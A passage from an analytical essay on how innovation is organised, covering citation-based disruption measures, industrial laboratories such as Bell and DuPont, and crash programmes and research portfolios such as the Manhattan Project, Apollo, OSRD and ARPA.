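The paper scores −0.55 on the standard index, which suits work that built on a rival's result. It scores +0.61 on 1D, because 1D is an average that counts obscure references as heavily as famous ones, and obscure references nearly always produce high scores. Suppose a paper has 100 citations and one of its references has 40. Even if all 40 papers citing that reference also cite the new paper, another 60 cite the new paper without the reference, so the score is (60 − 40) / 100, or +0.2. A reference with fewer than half the new paper's citations cannot produce a negative score.

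This also weakens the test on celebrated papers. Such papers usually have far more citations than most of their references, so they tend to score highly on 1D whether they displaced earlier work or extended it. Among 511 Nobel Prize-winning papers, Lin and colleagues found 107 with negative scores on the standard index, and 106 of those had positive scores on 1D. Larger teams also receive more citations on average, which may explain some of their advantage on 1D.

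The reply is less successful at defending the 2019 result. Among papers with the same number of references, those by larger teams were more likely than those by single authors to be in the most developmental 5 per cent. This supports the claim that large teams develop science, but not the claim that small teams disrupt it, since large teams might produce more of both kinds of work. The two preprints also disagree about whether the standard index falls as reference lists grow. Huang and Xie report a steep fall up to about 30 entries, while Lin and colleagues find no consistent trend among papers with the same team size. This may be partly because their samples differ. For now, the evidence that large teams do more developmental work is reasonably good, but who appears to do more disruptive work depends on the measure.

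### From averages to exceptional breakthroughs

The sodium condensate also shows that any disruption score can miss an advance in capability. A condensate a hundred times larger than the previous one advances the frontier on size, even if every later paper that cites it also cites the earlier one. Many famous technical advances are of this kind, including Edison's longer-lasting lamp.

The works in these studies are also not very exceptional. Wu and colleagues' 2019 sample contained 42 million papers, according to The Scientist, so the top 5 per cent is about two million. Lemley's dispute with his critics was about 33 inventions. A pattern that holds across two million papers need not hold for a few dozen of the most important. Nobel Prize-winning papers are a closer comparison, and Huang and Xie found that they have 6.45 authors on average, against 2.22 for other papers from the same fields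 and decades. But a few very long author lists could raise that average considerably, and we can't tell from the number of authors whether a rival was close behind.

The statistics still give rough odds. If single authors write a fifth of all papers, and a team paper is 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to reach 1,000 citations, single authors will write about 4 per cent of the papers that reach that level. Very influential papers by one person should be unusual but still appear regularly.

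Those odds apply only to published work. The physicists who started the first reactor did not announce it in a journal, and a database of wartime papers would show almost nothing of the Manhattan Project. Even a public record may name very few of the people involved. Someone who relied on Carlson's original patent would think xerography was one man's invention and miss the parts played by Battelle and Haloid. Individuals' work can be kept secret too, as Szilard's idea of a chain reaction was, but governments and companies have more to hide and more means of hiding it. Counts of published work therefore probably understate what large organisations have done, particularly in wartime.

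## Industrial laboratories

An industrial laboratory differs from an inventor's workshop in that it can outlast any one inventor, and from a university in that its owner expects to profit from the results. The records of individual laboratories are better evidence than patent counts of how an employer chose the work, paid for it and brought people together.

### From workshop to laboratory

Thomas Edison's establishment at Menlo Park, New Jersey, opened in 1876, is a borderline case of the industrial laboratory. He employed chemists, physicists and engineers alongside machinists, carpenters and glassblowers. Fuqua School of Business' *The New Architecture of American Innovation* therefore presents it as the first industrial research laboratory. But Complexity Science Hub's *Industrial Research Labs Were Invented in Europe* places Edison among the craftsmen who worked by trial and error, and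 traces the industrial laboratory to the German-speaking countries. German chemical firms had already begun hiring academic chemists in the late 1860s.

Menlo Park had the mixed staff of an industrial laboratory but not its permanence. Work there dwindled in the early 1880s, when Edison moved to New York to build up his lighting business. General Electric, which grew partly out of that business, started a laboratory in 1900 that did not depend on him.

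In *Inventing Modern Invention*, Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2024) studied 1.6 million American patents and found that invention shifted abruptly from workshops to laboratories in the early 1920s. The number of scientists and engineers in industrial laboratories more than doubled between 1921 and 1927, according to Works in Progress' *Whatever happened to the industrial R&D lab?* By 1945 engineers made up 0.7 per cent of the American population but accounted for a quarter of the country's patents. Laboratory teams were more likely than other teams to work together repeatedly and to combine technologies that nobody had combined before.

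After the 1970s this advantage reversed, and company teams produced less novel work than teams outside companies. The comparison also can't separate the effect of a laboratory from that of hiring good engineers. A new combination of technologies doesn't necessarily perform better than an old one.

### The transistor at Bell

In *The Link Between Science and Invention* (1962), the economist Richard Nelson reconstructed the invention of the transistor from Bell's records and conversations with its scientists. A transistor is an amplifier, a device in which a weak electrical signal controls a stronger one. In 1945 vacuum tubes did this job, but they were bulky and used a lot of power. Many physicists suspected that a semiconductor, a material that conducts electricity less well than a metal, could do it better.

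In the summer of 1945 the physicist William Shockley persuaded Bell's research director, Mervin Kelly, to gather the laboratory's specialists on solid materials into one department. The managers chose the field and the people, and hired John Bardeen from outside. A physical chemist and a circuit expert later joined Walter Brattain and the other physicists. The managers gave the department about $500,000 a year, enough for twenty to thirty scientists, fewer than half of whom worked on semiconductors.

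Early reports described the purpose as learning more about semiconductors. They mentioned possible devices only as examples, and the managers did not choose one. Nelson thinks this was sensible, because a better understanding of semiconductors would probably help the telephone business even if nobody built an amplifier.

Shockley's first design did not work. He planned to apply an electric field from outside a crystal to change the number of electrons free to carry current inside it. He calculated that this would amplify a signal, but in experiments in 1946 and 1947 the effect was about a thousandth of what he had predicted, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Bardeen suggested that the crystal's surface was trapping the electrons, so the field hardly changed the number that could move.

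Bardeen and Brattain then ran experiments to test this idea and look for a way round the problem. In late 1947, they placed two metal contacts close together on a piece of germanium. When they connected a battery to one contact, more current flowed through the other. They had made an amplifier, which became known as the point-contact transistor, but it did not work the way Shockley had planned.

Explaining how the point-contact transistor worked led to a better design. Electrons and "holes" both carry current in a semiconductor. A hole is a place where an electron is missing, and it behaves like a positive charge. Impurities determine which kind of carrier is more common in a crystal. Physicists had ignored the rarer kind, but the point-contact transistor worked because one contact added it to the crystal. Once Shockley understood this, he worked out the theory of the junction transistor,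 in which a thin layer of one type of semiconductor lies between two layers of the opposite type.

The junction transistor needed very pure and regular crystals. Bell's staff developed ways to grow single crystals from molten germanium and purify them, and they had a reliable junction transistor by 1951. Nobody had thought of this design in 1945, so nobody could have chosen it then.

Nelson estimates that about thirteen people played a major part. They had no timetable or fixed division of labour, and when a colleague's problem interested them, they dropped their own work to help. But he admits that he found few specific examples of this informal help.

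Bell discouraged its researchers from developing a device beyond a simple working model, and in 1948 it set up a separate group under Jack Morton to turn the transistor into a product. By 1950 more people were working on development than on research. Early transistors were handmade, and their performance could change if someone slammed a door. Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing company, began producing them in 1951, and the first hearing aids to use transistors went on sale around the end of 1952, five years after the demonstration. A decade later, Americans still spent about twice as much on vacuum tubes as on transistors.

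Someone else would soon have made the point-contact transistor if Bell had not. Nelson thinks wartime research on germanium at Purdue University might have led to it, and in 1948 Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker independently built a similar device near Paris. Bell had a greater advantage in the next stage, when its theorists, crystal growers and development engineers could all work on the improved design.

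### Nylon at DuPont

DuPont's path to nylon began in 1926, when Charles Stine, who ran the chemical company's central research department, persuaded its executives to pay for science with no obvious practical use. The American Chemical Society's *Wallace Carothers and the Development of Nylon* recounts that he promised prestige and easier recruitment, and mentioned only last that the work might produce something useful. Stine hired Wallace Carothers, a young Harvard chemist, by offering him the freedom to choose his own research problems and nearly twice his Harvard salary.

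In 1928 Carothers began studying polymers, which are very long molecules made of repeated small units, to show that ordinary chemical bonds held them together. In April 1930 his colleague Julian Hill pulled a thread from a hot polymer and found that stretching it after it cooled made it strong and elastic. But all the fibres of this type melted in boiling water, so they were unsuitable for washable clothes. By 1933 the work had stopped.

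Elmer Bolton, who had succeeded Stine in 1930, wanted research to have clearly defined uses. Carothers had given up on fibres for a time, but Bolton pressed him to try again. The team made the polymer now called nylon in February 1935, and Bolton chose it for development that July. The Biographical Memoirs entry on Bolton praises his sense of when to move a discovery into development. Such tributes are usually generous, but Bolton's persistence with fibres supports this one.

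The remaining work was mostly engineering. One of the two ingredients was only a laboratory curiosity. The polymer began to break down near its melting point, so the engineers had to keep it under very high pressure while they forced it through tiny holes. According to Distillations, the staff scaled up production from one ounce to 2,000 pounds. They tested nearly every step in a pilot plant before building the factory, but thirty scientists were still looking for a suitable yarn coating when the factory's steel frame was up. Full production began in December 1939, and nylon stockings went on sale across the United States in May 1940.

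Estimates of what it cost to develop nylon differ more than tenfold. The American Chemical Society says that more than 230 chemists and engineers worked on it at a cost of $27 million. But in 1938 a representative of Imperial Chemical Industries, DuPont's British partner, reported that research and development had cost about $1.96 million, including the pilot plant and preparations for selling nylon. The first factory, which cost about $8 million, accounts for only part of the difference. The lower figure is more credible because it comes from a confidential report written at the time by a partner that could observe DuPont's work closely.

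In both cases, a product went on sale about five years after the demonstration. Bell's scientists chose their own route to the amplifier, whereas DuPont's manager insisted on a fibre after an unexpected result showed that one might be possible.

DuPont's own staff invented nylon, but only ten of the 25 important products and processes that the company introduced between 1920 and 1949 came from its staff's inventions. It bought or licensed most of the others and then applied its skill in engineering and sales. David Hounshell and John Kenly Smith's history of DuPont research (1988) describes how later managers took nylon as a model and spent heavily on fundamental research to find "new nylons", with disappointing results.

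### Which features made the difference

Admirers of these laboratories usually credit their success to secure funding, a mix of disciplines in one place, closeness to a user with hard problems, and freedom over method. Two other company groups help to test this explanation: Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), famous for inventions that made other companies rich, and Lockheed's Skunk Works, famous for building secret aircraft quickly.

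| | Bell (transistor) | DuPont (nylon) | Xerox PARC | Skunk Works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Secure for years | Secure, with more pressure for products after 1930 | Secure for years | Mostly contract by contract |
| People working together | Physicists, chemists, metallurgists | Chemists, later also engineers | Computer scientists, engineers, physicists | Designers and aircraft builders |
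| Link to a user | Strong | Strong once the goal was a fibre | Weak for computers, strong for printers | Very strong |
| Who chose the goal | Mostly the scientists | Managers, from 1934 | Mostly the scientists | The customer |

Xerox, which had grown rich on Chester Carlson's photocopying process, opened its PARC laboratory in 1970. By 1973 the laboratory's staff had built the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and a graphical screen, and they later connected Altos in an office network. Xerox did not sell a computer of this kind until 1981, when it charged more than $16,000 for each workstation. Apple and others made far more money from the same ideas.

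PARC invented both a computer and the laser printer, but Xerox succeeded only with the printer, which probably earned enough to repay the cost of the whole laboratory. Both came from the same organisation, with the same funding and much the same freedom, so those features can't explain the difference. The printer was close to a copier, which Xerox already knew how to make, sell and repair, while the computer needed new factories, new customers and a new sales force. PARC's experience suggests that secure funding and talented people may be enough for a demonstration, but that a product also needs a part of the company that wants it.

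Bell's researchers worked in the same building as the development engineers, and Western Electric had a ready customer in AT&T's telephone companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rebuild Corporate Research for a Stronger American Future* claims that this closeness also helped the research itself, because practical problems led the researchers to fundamental discoveries. The history of the transistor supports this claim, since Bardeen's theory of surfaces began as an explanation of why Shockley's amplifier had failed.

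The Skunk Works shows how fast a small group can work when someone else has already set the goal. In 1943 Clarence "Kelly" Johnson's team of fewer than 200 people built the XP-80, a prototype American jet fighter, in 143 days. Their U-2 spy plane first flew in August 1955, about eight months after work began. Johnson's designers worked beside the people building the aircraft, and they answered to a few officials instead of a large committee.

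But Johnson's team built these aircraft partly from existing technology. The XP-80 prototype used a British engine, and the U-2 used an existing American one. When the Skunk Works had to develop new methods as well, it was slower. The A-12, a much faster spy plane built largely of titanium, first flew in April 1962, more than two and a half years after the government chose Lockheed's design. Even that was quick, but the difference suggests that small size and secrecy save more time when the main task is to combine existing technologies.

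The effect of freedom over method is hard to test because all four groups had a good deal of it. Freedom over goals varied much more, and even Bell allowed less than its reputation implies. Bell controlled the direction of research mainly through hiring, employing no geneticists and few organic chemists. It could also ask a scientist who wandered too far from communications to come back or leave. Karl Jansky, who discovered radio waves from the Milky Way while at Bell, was among those asked to change direction. *Back to the future of industrial research* (Lenfle and Le Masson, 2025) likewise found that General Electric, AT&T and DuPont carefully integrated research into company strategy.

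All four groups are famous, so comparing them reveals little about how often similar laboratories fail. *When the Corporation Almost Displaced the Entrepreneur* recounts how RCA, a pioneer of American consumer electronics, also had a large research organisation, but its VideoDisc failed in the market in the 1980s. The evidence is strongest that closeness to a user matters, because PARC's two inventions had different fates even though they came from the same laboratory. The case for secure funding rests mostly on the early stages of open-ended research. Nelson doubts that a small company could have paid for two years of expensive work like Bell's without any promise of a product.

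### Monopoly and the 1956 consent decree

AT&T could be this patient because it had a near-monopoly on American telephone service. Regulators allowed it to charge enough to cover its costs and earn a return on its investment. Its local telephone companies paid it a small percentage of their revenue, which helped fund research, while Western Electric paid for work on equipment it would manufacture. Telephone customers therefore paid for Bell's research through their bills, and no competitor could undercut AT&T by doing without a laboratory.

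In 1949 the American government sued AT&T for shutting other manufacturers out of the market for telephone equipment. The two sides settled in 1956 through a consent decree, a court-enforced agreement. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license all its existing patents without charging royalties, including those unrelated to telephones.

In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues tested whether the Bell decree helped other inventors. They matched Bell's patents with comparable ones from other owners and used later citations to measure how much new invention built on each group. In their 2017 working paper, Watzinger and colleagues estimated that the decree increased invention building on Bell's patents by 17 per cent, with young and small companies responsible for most of the increase.

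The increase was lasting, but it occurred only outside telecommunications, probably because AT&T's telephone companies continued to buy from Western Electric. A new manufacturer of telephone equipment could use Bell's patents for free but would still have had few customers.

These results show that Bell's control of its patents had been holding other inventors back, but not that the country would have been better off without the monopoly. The decree opened up inventions that AT&T had already paid for, so we can't learn from it whether a company that faced competition, or one that expected to lose its patents, would have funded the same research.

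### Why corporate laboratories shrank

From the 1980s large American companies did less science of their own. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, found that publications by company scientists fell in a range of industries between 1980 and 2006. Investors also came to value a company's scientific research less, although they valued its patents as much as before. Arora and his colleagues linked the change to globalisation and companies' narrower product ranges, and found little sign that science had become less useful to inventors.

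The explanation about product range fits Nelson's 1962 argument that nobody can predict which product basic research will help, so a company with many products is more likely to be able to use the result. A company that sells off its side businesses therefore has less reason to pay for such research. AT&T is an extreme case, since its break-up in 1984 separated it from the local telephone companies whose revenue had supported Bell Labs.

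Companies increasingly relied on universities and start-ups instead of their own laboratories, as Conversable Economist's *Time for a Return of Large Corporation Research Labs* (2019) describes. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2019), in *The Changing Structure of American Innovation*, argue that universities and start-ups cannot fully replace corporate laboratories. University research often needs much more work before it can become a product, and small firms rarely have enough specialists in different fields to do that work. At Bell Labs, for example, the physicists who developed the transistor depended on the laboratory's metallurgists for pure crystals.

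The later *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) found that patents had become less likely to draw on novel science, and that this decline was correlated with large firms' withdrawal from research. The withdrawal may not have caused the decline, because companies may have left fields in which new science was already becoming harder to use. The patent study by Hartog and colleagues also weakens the case for bringing back the old laboratories, since company teams had lost their lead in novelty by the time many of the laboratories were shrinking.

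Some AI companies have revived the large industrial laboratory, with several of its older features. In Harvard Growth Lab's *Industrial Research Labs Powered the Golden Age of U.S. Innovation* (2026), Frank Neffke, who worked on the patent study, says that Google, Facebook and Amazon have led this revival and that industrial laboratories, not academic ones, now produce the important breakthroughs in AI. These companies can pay for research out of their large businesses, as AT&T did, and test the results in their own products. AI companies without such a business depend more on investors, so their funding is less secure. The patent data end in 2000, so Neffke's comparison is an informed opinion, not a result of the study. He and his colleagues leave open whether today's corporate laboratories produce radical inventions or mainly incremental ones.

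## Crash programmes and research portfolios

A company that runs a laboratory eventually wants its money back. A government that fears defeat or humiliation by a rival may start a crash programme because it cares more about getting a result quickly than about the cost. Governments under the same pressure have also spread money over many separate projects, and the two approaches produced very different results.

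### What a crash programme needs

A crash programme needs largely known science, a goal that its managers can specify, one customer, and a deadline that matters more than cost. Politicians often call for a Manhattan Project to cure cancer or replace oil, but few such goals meet these conditions.

Even when the science is largely known, a programme can meet unpleasant surprises. When Groves took charge in September 1942, nobody had run a reactor, but physicists had good reason to expect a chain reaction and had identified two materials that should explode, uranium-235 and plutonium. *Lessons of the Manhattan Project* (Norris 2008) describes the task as large-scale engineering based on sound but barely tested theories. In 1944, the Los Alamos scientists found that reactor-made plutonium contained a heavier isotope of the element, which would start the chain reaction too early in the simple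 bomb they had planned. They had to crush a ball of plutonium with precisely shaped explosives instead. Ord suggests that the managers might have given up on plutonium if they had foreseen this difficulty.

A specified goal and a single customer matter because together they define success. The American government wanted a bomb that an aircraft could carry, and it did not have to persuade anyone else to buy one. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009) contrasts this with federal energy research after the 1973 oil embargo. Energy researchers had to diversify supplies, protect the environment and produce something that private firms would buy, and these aims sometimes conflicted. A 2010 paper by David Mowery, Richard Nelson and Ben Martin, described in Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?*,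 made a similar argument about climate policy. Neither the bomb nor the Moon landing depended on large numbers of people and firms adopting new technologies.

Lack of money doesn't fully explain the disappointing results in energy. By Stine's figures, in 2008 dollars, the government spent $118 billion on energy research between 1974 and 2008, compared with $98 billion on Apollo. Average annual spending was lower than Apollo's over the whole period, but from 1975 to 1980 it matched Apollo's at about $7 billion. One of the largest ventures was the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress created to support projects that industry considered too risky. Unlike the atomic bomb, synthetic fuels had to compete on price with existing alternatives, and the corporation closed in 1986, partly because oil had become cheap again.

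The Manhattan Project's managers cared far more about the deadline than about cost. Stine cites an original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944 and a final bill of $2.2 billion by the end of 1946, roughly fifteen times as much. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank cheque, without knowing what the project was. When Groves decided that another design for a key component of the uranium plant would be better, workers stripped out and replaced the machines in a new factory that was almost fully equipped to make the old design. Norris warns against copying this practice of starting one stage before the previous one is finished. Congressional committees later blamed it for wasting billions of dollars on Cold War planes, missiles and tanks, many of them defective.

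### Where the Manhattan Project's money went

The American bomb effort was tiny at first. Ord puts its spending at about $15 million in the three years before Groves took over and about $1.8 billion in the three years after. In 1944 the project spent $15 million roughly every six days. The early money paid for laboratory work under a badly run committee, and most of the later money paid for factories.

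The factories were expensive mainly because of the chemistry of uranium. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that the bomb needed. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so engineers had to separate the two by their slight difference in weight. They built plants for three methods at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The most expensive was gaseous diffusion, in which pumps force a uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter molecules cross slightly more easily. Plutonium, which the project made in reactors at Hanford in Washington State, is a different element, so chemists could separate it from uranium much more cheaply.

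Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists the cost of each site to the end of 1945. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) also separates the cost of "plant" from that of day-to-day operations.

| Part of the project | Cost ($ million) | Share of total | Portion spent on plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | 512 | 27% | 89% |
| Electromagnetic separation | 478 | 25% | 63% |
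| Thermal diffusion | 16 | 1% | 68% |
| Oak Ridge headquarters and utilities | 156 | 8% | 65% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | 390 | 21% | 87% |
| Uranium and other special materials | 103 | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% | 50% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% | 91% |
| Everything else | 91 | 5% | 55% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% | 73% |

Ord writes that isotope separation took about 60 per cent of the budget, which is also his figure for the whole Oak Ridge site. His figure for separation is fair if we count the site's headquarters and utilities, which mainly served the three separation plants and bring the total to 61 per cent. The plants alone took 53 per cent.

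The original accounts don't define "plant", and Wellerstein guesses that it covers construction and other one-off purchases. It must be broader than buildings, because it includes nearly all the money for research and development. Even without Los Alamos and other research, plant spending comes to 68 per cent of the whole budget, close to the two thirds that Ord gives for construction.

The Manhattan Project built a system for making bombs, which kept working after the first few. Brookings divides the project's cost by the four devices it produced in 1945 and gets an average of $5 billion each, in 1996 dollars, but this assigns the entire cost of the factories to those four devices. A fifth bomb would have cost far less, though Wellerstein doubts that anyone kept the records needed to say how much.

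The workforce was divided in much the same way as the budget. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says the Army's organisation operated in many ways like any large construction company, buying land, hiring subcontractors and building housing. At the peak in June 1944, contractors employed just over 125,000 people on the project, about one in every thousand Americans and one in five hundred workers. Conditions were bad and turnover was high, so about half a million people worked on it at some point. Ord calculates that they put in about 220,000 person-years, two thirds of them in construction. The Atomic Heritage Foundation estimated for him that 6,000 to 10,000 scientists took part, which is at most 2 per cent of the half million.

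Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that the scientists had been necessary to build the bomb but not sufficient.

### The bomb's share of the economy

Published estimates of the project's peak share of American output differ by a factor of eight. At one point Ord puts it at about 0.05 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. Stine puts it at 0.4 per cent, as do Berg and Ho (2025) in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI.

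Ord reports that the Manhattan Project spent $1.83 billion up to August 1945, 51 per cent of it in 1944. Moneyzine's *How Much Did the Manhattan Project Cost* gives American GDP in 1944 as $224.4 billion.

Spending in 1944 = 0.51 × $1.83 billion = $0.93 billion

Share of GDP = $0.93 billion / $224.4 billion = 0.42 per cent

The higher estimate is right. Ord gives 0.4 per cent later in the same work, so his figure of one two-thousandth is almost certainly a slip. A two-thousandth of GDP would have been $112 million, which the project spent in about six weeks of 1944. The GDP figure comes from a personal finance website, but even if it were wrong by 10 per cent, the share would still be between 0.38 and 0.46 per cent.

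Stine's share is right, but her date for the peak, 1946, is probably wrong, since the war had ended by then. She also puts peak spending at 1 per cent of federal spending. If the same sum was 0.4 per cent of GDP, federal spending must have been about 40 per cent of GDP. That was roughly true in 1944, but by 1946 it had fallen to about a quarter. Brookings also gives 1944 as the year of highest spending.

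Spending 0.4 per cent of GDP on an untested weapon was extraordinary, but it stood out less in a war economy. The United States spent three times as much on tanks, and the whole bomb programme cost as much as nine days of the war. Groves had managed more than $8 billion of army construction between 1940 and 1942, about four times the cost of the bomb. A peacetime government would have found it much harder to spend the same share of GDP.

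### Apollo

NASA, the American space agency, did get a similar share in peacetime, although it was competing with the Soviet Union. In April 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked whether the United States could beat the Soviets to the Moon, or win at some other dramatic project in space. NASA had considered plans for a landing since 1959, so it could answer quickly. The goal was specific partly because Kennedy wanted one that American engineers could reach first. He then set the end of the decade as the deadline.

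Historians have quoted two totals for the cost of Apollo, $19.4 billion and $25.4 billion. For *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, Dreier (2019) went through NASA's annual budget submissions, each of which listed the money the agency had actually committed two years earlier. He added construction and staff costs from internal documents and reached $25.8 billion for 1960 to 1973, within 2 per cent of the higher figure, which NASA reported to Congress in 1973. The lower figure comes from a widely copied table that leaves out ground facilities and salaries. The table also shows no spending on the Saturn I rocket before the 1964 financial year, although the rocket first flew in 1961.

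Apollo's managers mainly paid engineers to design, test and build a small number of very complicated machines, whereas Groves had mainly paid for factories on the Manhattan Project. Rockets took $9.4 billion, or 36 per cent of Apollo's spending, and spacecraft took $8.1 billion, or 31 per cent, though these figures probably include some of the contractors' own factory costs. Ground facilities, salaries and overheads together came to $5.2 billion, about a fifth, and development and operations made up the remaining $3.1 billion.

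Apollo's peak share of GDP is less certain than the bomb's. Stine gives 0.4 per cent for 1966, but she relied on the table that Dreier rejects. Dreier's total is a third higher, so if the costs missing from the table were spread over the years like the rest, the peak was about 0.5 per cent. Berg and Ho give 0.8 per cent, but that is for the whole of NASA. About three fifths of NASA's money in this period went on the lunar effort, which again puts Apollo's peak at about 0.5 per cent.

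NASA's workforce was much larger than Groves's. Roger Launius, formerly NASA's chief historian, puts it at about 36,000 government staff and 377,000 contractor employees in the mid-1960s. These figures also cover the whole agency.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in dollars of the time | $1.83 billion to August 1945 | $25.8 billion, 1960 to 1973 |
| Peak year | 1944 | 1966 |
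| Peak share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4 to 0.5% |
| Peak workforce | 125,000 | about 410,000, all of NASA |
| Largest expense | Separating uranium | Rockets |

Both programmes spent most of their money well before they reached their goals. Apollo's spending peaked three years before the first landing, and The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* argues that this early money helped NASA meet the deadline. Most later NASA programmes had to wait longer for their money and fell behind schedule. The Society campaigns for space exploration, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The conclusion is still plausible, because engineers who can't afford to solve a hard problem early will have to solve it later, when it delays everything else. But a programme that gets its money early usually has strong political support too, which may help in other ways.

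Support for Apollo did not last. The final landing was in December 1972, and NASA requested no more Apollo money for the 1974 financial year. The last Saturn rockets flew in 1973 and 1975. The government wanted no more Moon landings, but it did want many more bombs, so Oak Ridge and Hanford went on producing material for them for decades.

### The Office of Scientific Research and Development

During the war that produced the atomic bomb, the United States also ran a very large research portfolio. President Franklin Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) in 1941 under the engineer Vannevar Bush. The OSRD signed more than 2,000 contracts with universities and companies instead of building a large laboratory system of its own. The contracts totalled roughly half a billion dollars, less than a third of the cost of the bomb. Contractors developed new kinds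 of radar and the proximity fuze, which makes a shell explode near its target. They also worked on penicillin and malaria drugs.

Bush wanted the OSRD to produce results that soldiers could use before the war ended, rather than to sponsor long-term basic science. Some of its projects were very large. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which worked on radar, employed nearly 4,000 people at its peak. A portfolio can therefore have a deadline and contain projects that look like small crash programmes. Unlike in a crash programme, though, no single result depends on all the projects.

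In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat used records of OSRD-funded inventions to study the effects of the funding after it ended. They found that places where contractors had done more of this work later produced more patents in the same technologies, an effect that lasted until at least the 1970s. These places also gained more high-technology businesses and jobs. Across the country, invention shifted towards the fields that the OSRD had supported.

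Bush's staff gave contracts to the best laboratories they could find, and these might have prospered anyway. Gross and Sampat dealt with this partly by comparing places and technologies before and after the war, so that a laboratory's existing strength would not count as an effect of the contracts. The effect of Cold War defence money is harder to rule out, because it went to many of the same places. Gross and Sampat attribute the lasting effect mainly to self-reinforcing growth, as firms and inventors gathered where others already worked. If so, some towns may have gained partly because others lost, and the country as a whole may have gained less than the local figures suggest. The evidence that the OSRD changed where Americans invented and what they worked on is much stronger than the evidence that it raised the total amount of invention.

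The atomic bomb was once a small part of this portfolio. Brookings's estimate of the bomb's cost includes the research that the OSRD and its predecessor paid for between 1940 and 1942. Once that research had made a bomb look feasible, the Army took over and built the factories.

Economists would say that the early research bought an option, the chance to make a much larger investment later without being obliged to. Suppose an agency can try twenty ideas for $1 million each, and two turn out to merit another $20 million each. Trying all twenty and developing the two good ones costs $60 million, while developing all twenty from the start would cost $420 million. The agency saves money only if a cheap trial can separate good ideas from bad ones. The ideas must also be substitutes or unrelated, because an agency that needs all twenty to work saves nothing by dropping the difficult ones. The approach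 is therefore less useful inside a crash programme, except where several methods could do the same job.

### The ARPA model

In 1958, after the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite, the American defence department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) to manage such options permanently. Like the OSRD, it pays outside researchers instead of running large laboratories. Its best-known project is the ARPANET, the computer network from which the internet grew.

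*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Pierre Azoulay, Erica Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) examines what is distinctive about the agency and its imitators, such as ARPA-E, which funds energy technology. It emphasises flexible administration and the authority of the programme managers, who usually come from a university or a company and stay for only a few years. Each manager designs a programme around a technical goal, chooses the projects and keeps checking their progress, and can give more money to those that are going well and end those that are not.

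Most research agencies instead fund the proposals that outside experts score highly, which tends to favour proposals that nobody dislikes. Two of Azoulay's co-authors, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, studied how ARPA-E's managers chose projects. The managers preferred proposals on which the reviewers disagreed, especially if at least one reviewer thought highly of the idea. This makes sense for someone buying options, because a bad project costs no more than its budget, while a very good one may be worth many times that. A risky proposal can therefore be a better purchase than one that everybody considers fairly good.

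The short terms have a similar purpose. A manager who will leave in a few years has less reason to protect an old project, and the next one brings different ideas. But the agency loses what each manager has learned, and a technology that needs fifteen years of steady support may have four or five managers. Azoulay and colleagues think the model suits young technologies with a clear mission, in fields where existing companies and funders are doing too little, rather than all public research.

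It is hard to say how well the model works. People usually defend it by citing the ARPANET and a few other famous successes. This is selection bias, since DARPA has also funded thousands of projects that are now forgotten. Most of those projects were bound to fail if managers were taking the risks they were supposed to take, so the failures are not evidence against the model either. A fair test would compare DARPA's whole portfolio with what another agency achieved on similar problems with the same money. The study of ARPA-E's choices shows that managers take more risks than ordinary reviewers would, but not that the risks are worth taking.

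Any such comparison would also have to consider who pays for the next stage. The Manhattan Project and the OSRD's contractors had the armed forces as a customer, and DARPA can offer them a promising weapon too. ARPA-E's inventions usually need private investors and buyers. Without them, a successful project may stop at a demonstration, because research costs little compared with putting its results to use. For the atomic bomb, the research before September 1942 cost less than 1 per cent of the total, and nearly all the rest went on turning its results into factories and a working weapon.

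## Pursuing several technical approaches at once

Groves built factories for three ways of separating uranium and others for making plutonium, although one good source of material would have been enough for a bomb. Parallel approaches like these make sense when only one of several solutions needs to succeed. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969) gives the usual reasons for them. The manager can choose later with better information, keeps other options open, and has some protection if one solution turns out badly.

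Giving two teams the same design, or duplication, protects a sponsor against an incompetent team or a fire, but if the design has a fatal flaw, both teams will fail. Different designs are less likely to share a flaw.

Overlapping the stages of a project is a different way to save time, and a manager who does it may still have no alternative if his only solution fails. Overlapping is wasteful when late research forces workers to rebuild something, while parallel approaches are wasteful even when one succeeds, because the sponsor has paid for alternatives that nobody needs.

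### Nelson's argument

In the 1950s economists at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, argued that the Air Force settled on its designs too early. *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (Klein, 1962) drew on about fifty case studies of military projects. Of six fighter aircraft, four ended up with different engines from those originally planned, and five needed extensive changes to the airframe. The scientific principles of radar were well known, but in ten of the twelve radar programmes that RAND examined, developers still spent several times as much after the first full-scale test as before it. Klein admits that this was not a statistical study, but a few bad managers probably don't explain surprises on this scale.

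Klein contrasted weapons development with bridge building, where engineers mostly know beforehand how a design will behave. Weapons developers learn by building, so they should delay choosing between designs if early work can reduce the uncertainty cheaply. Klein and Meckling (1958), in *Application of Operations Research to Development Decisions*, had already recommended starting with a wide range of alternatives and narrowing it as development went on.

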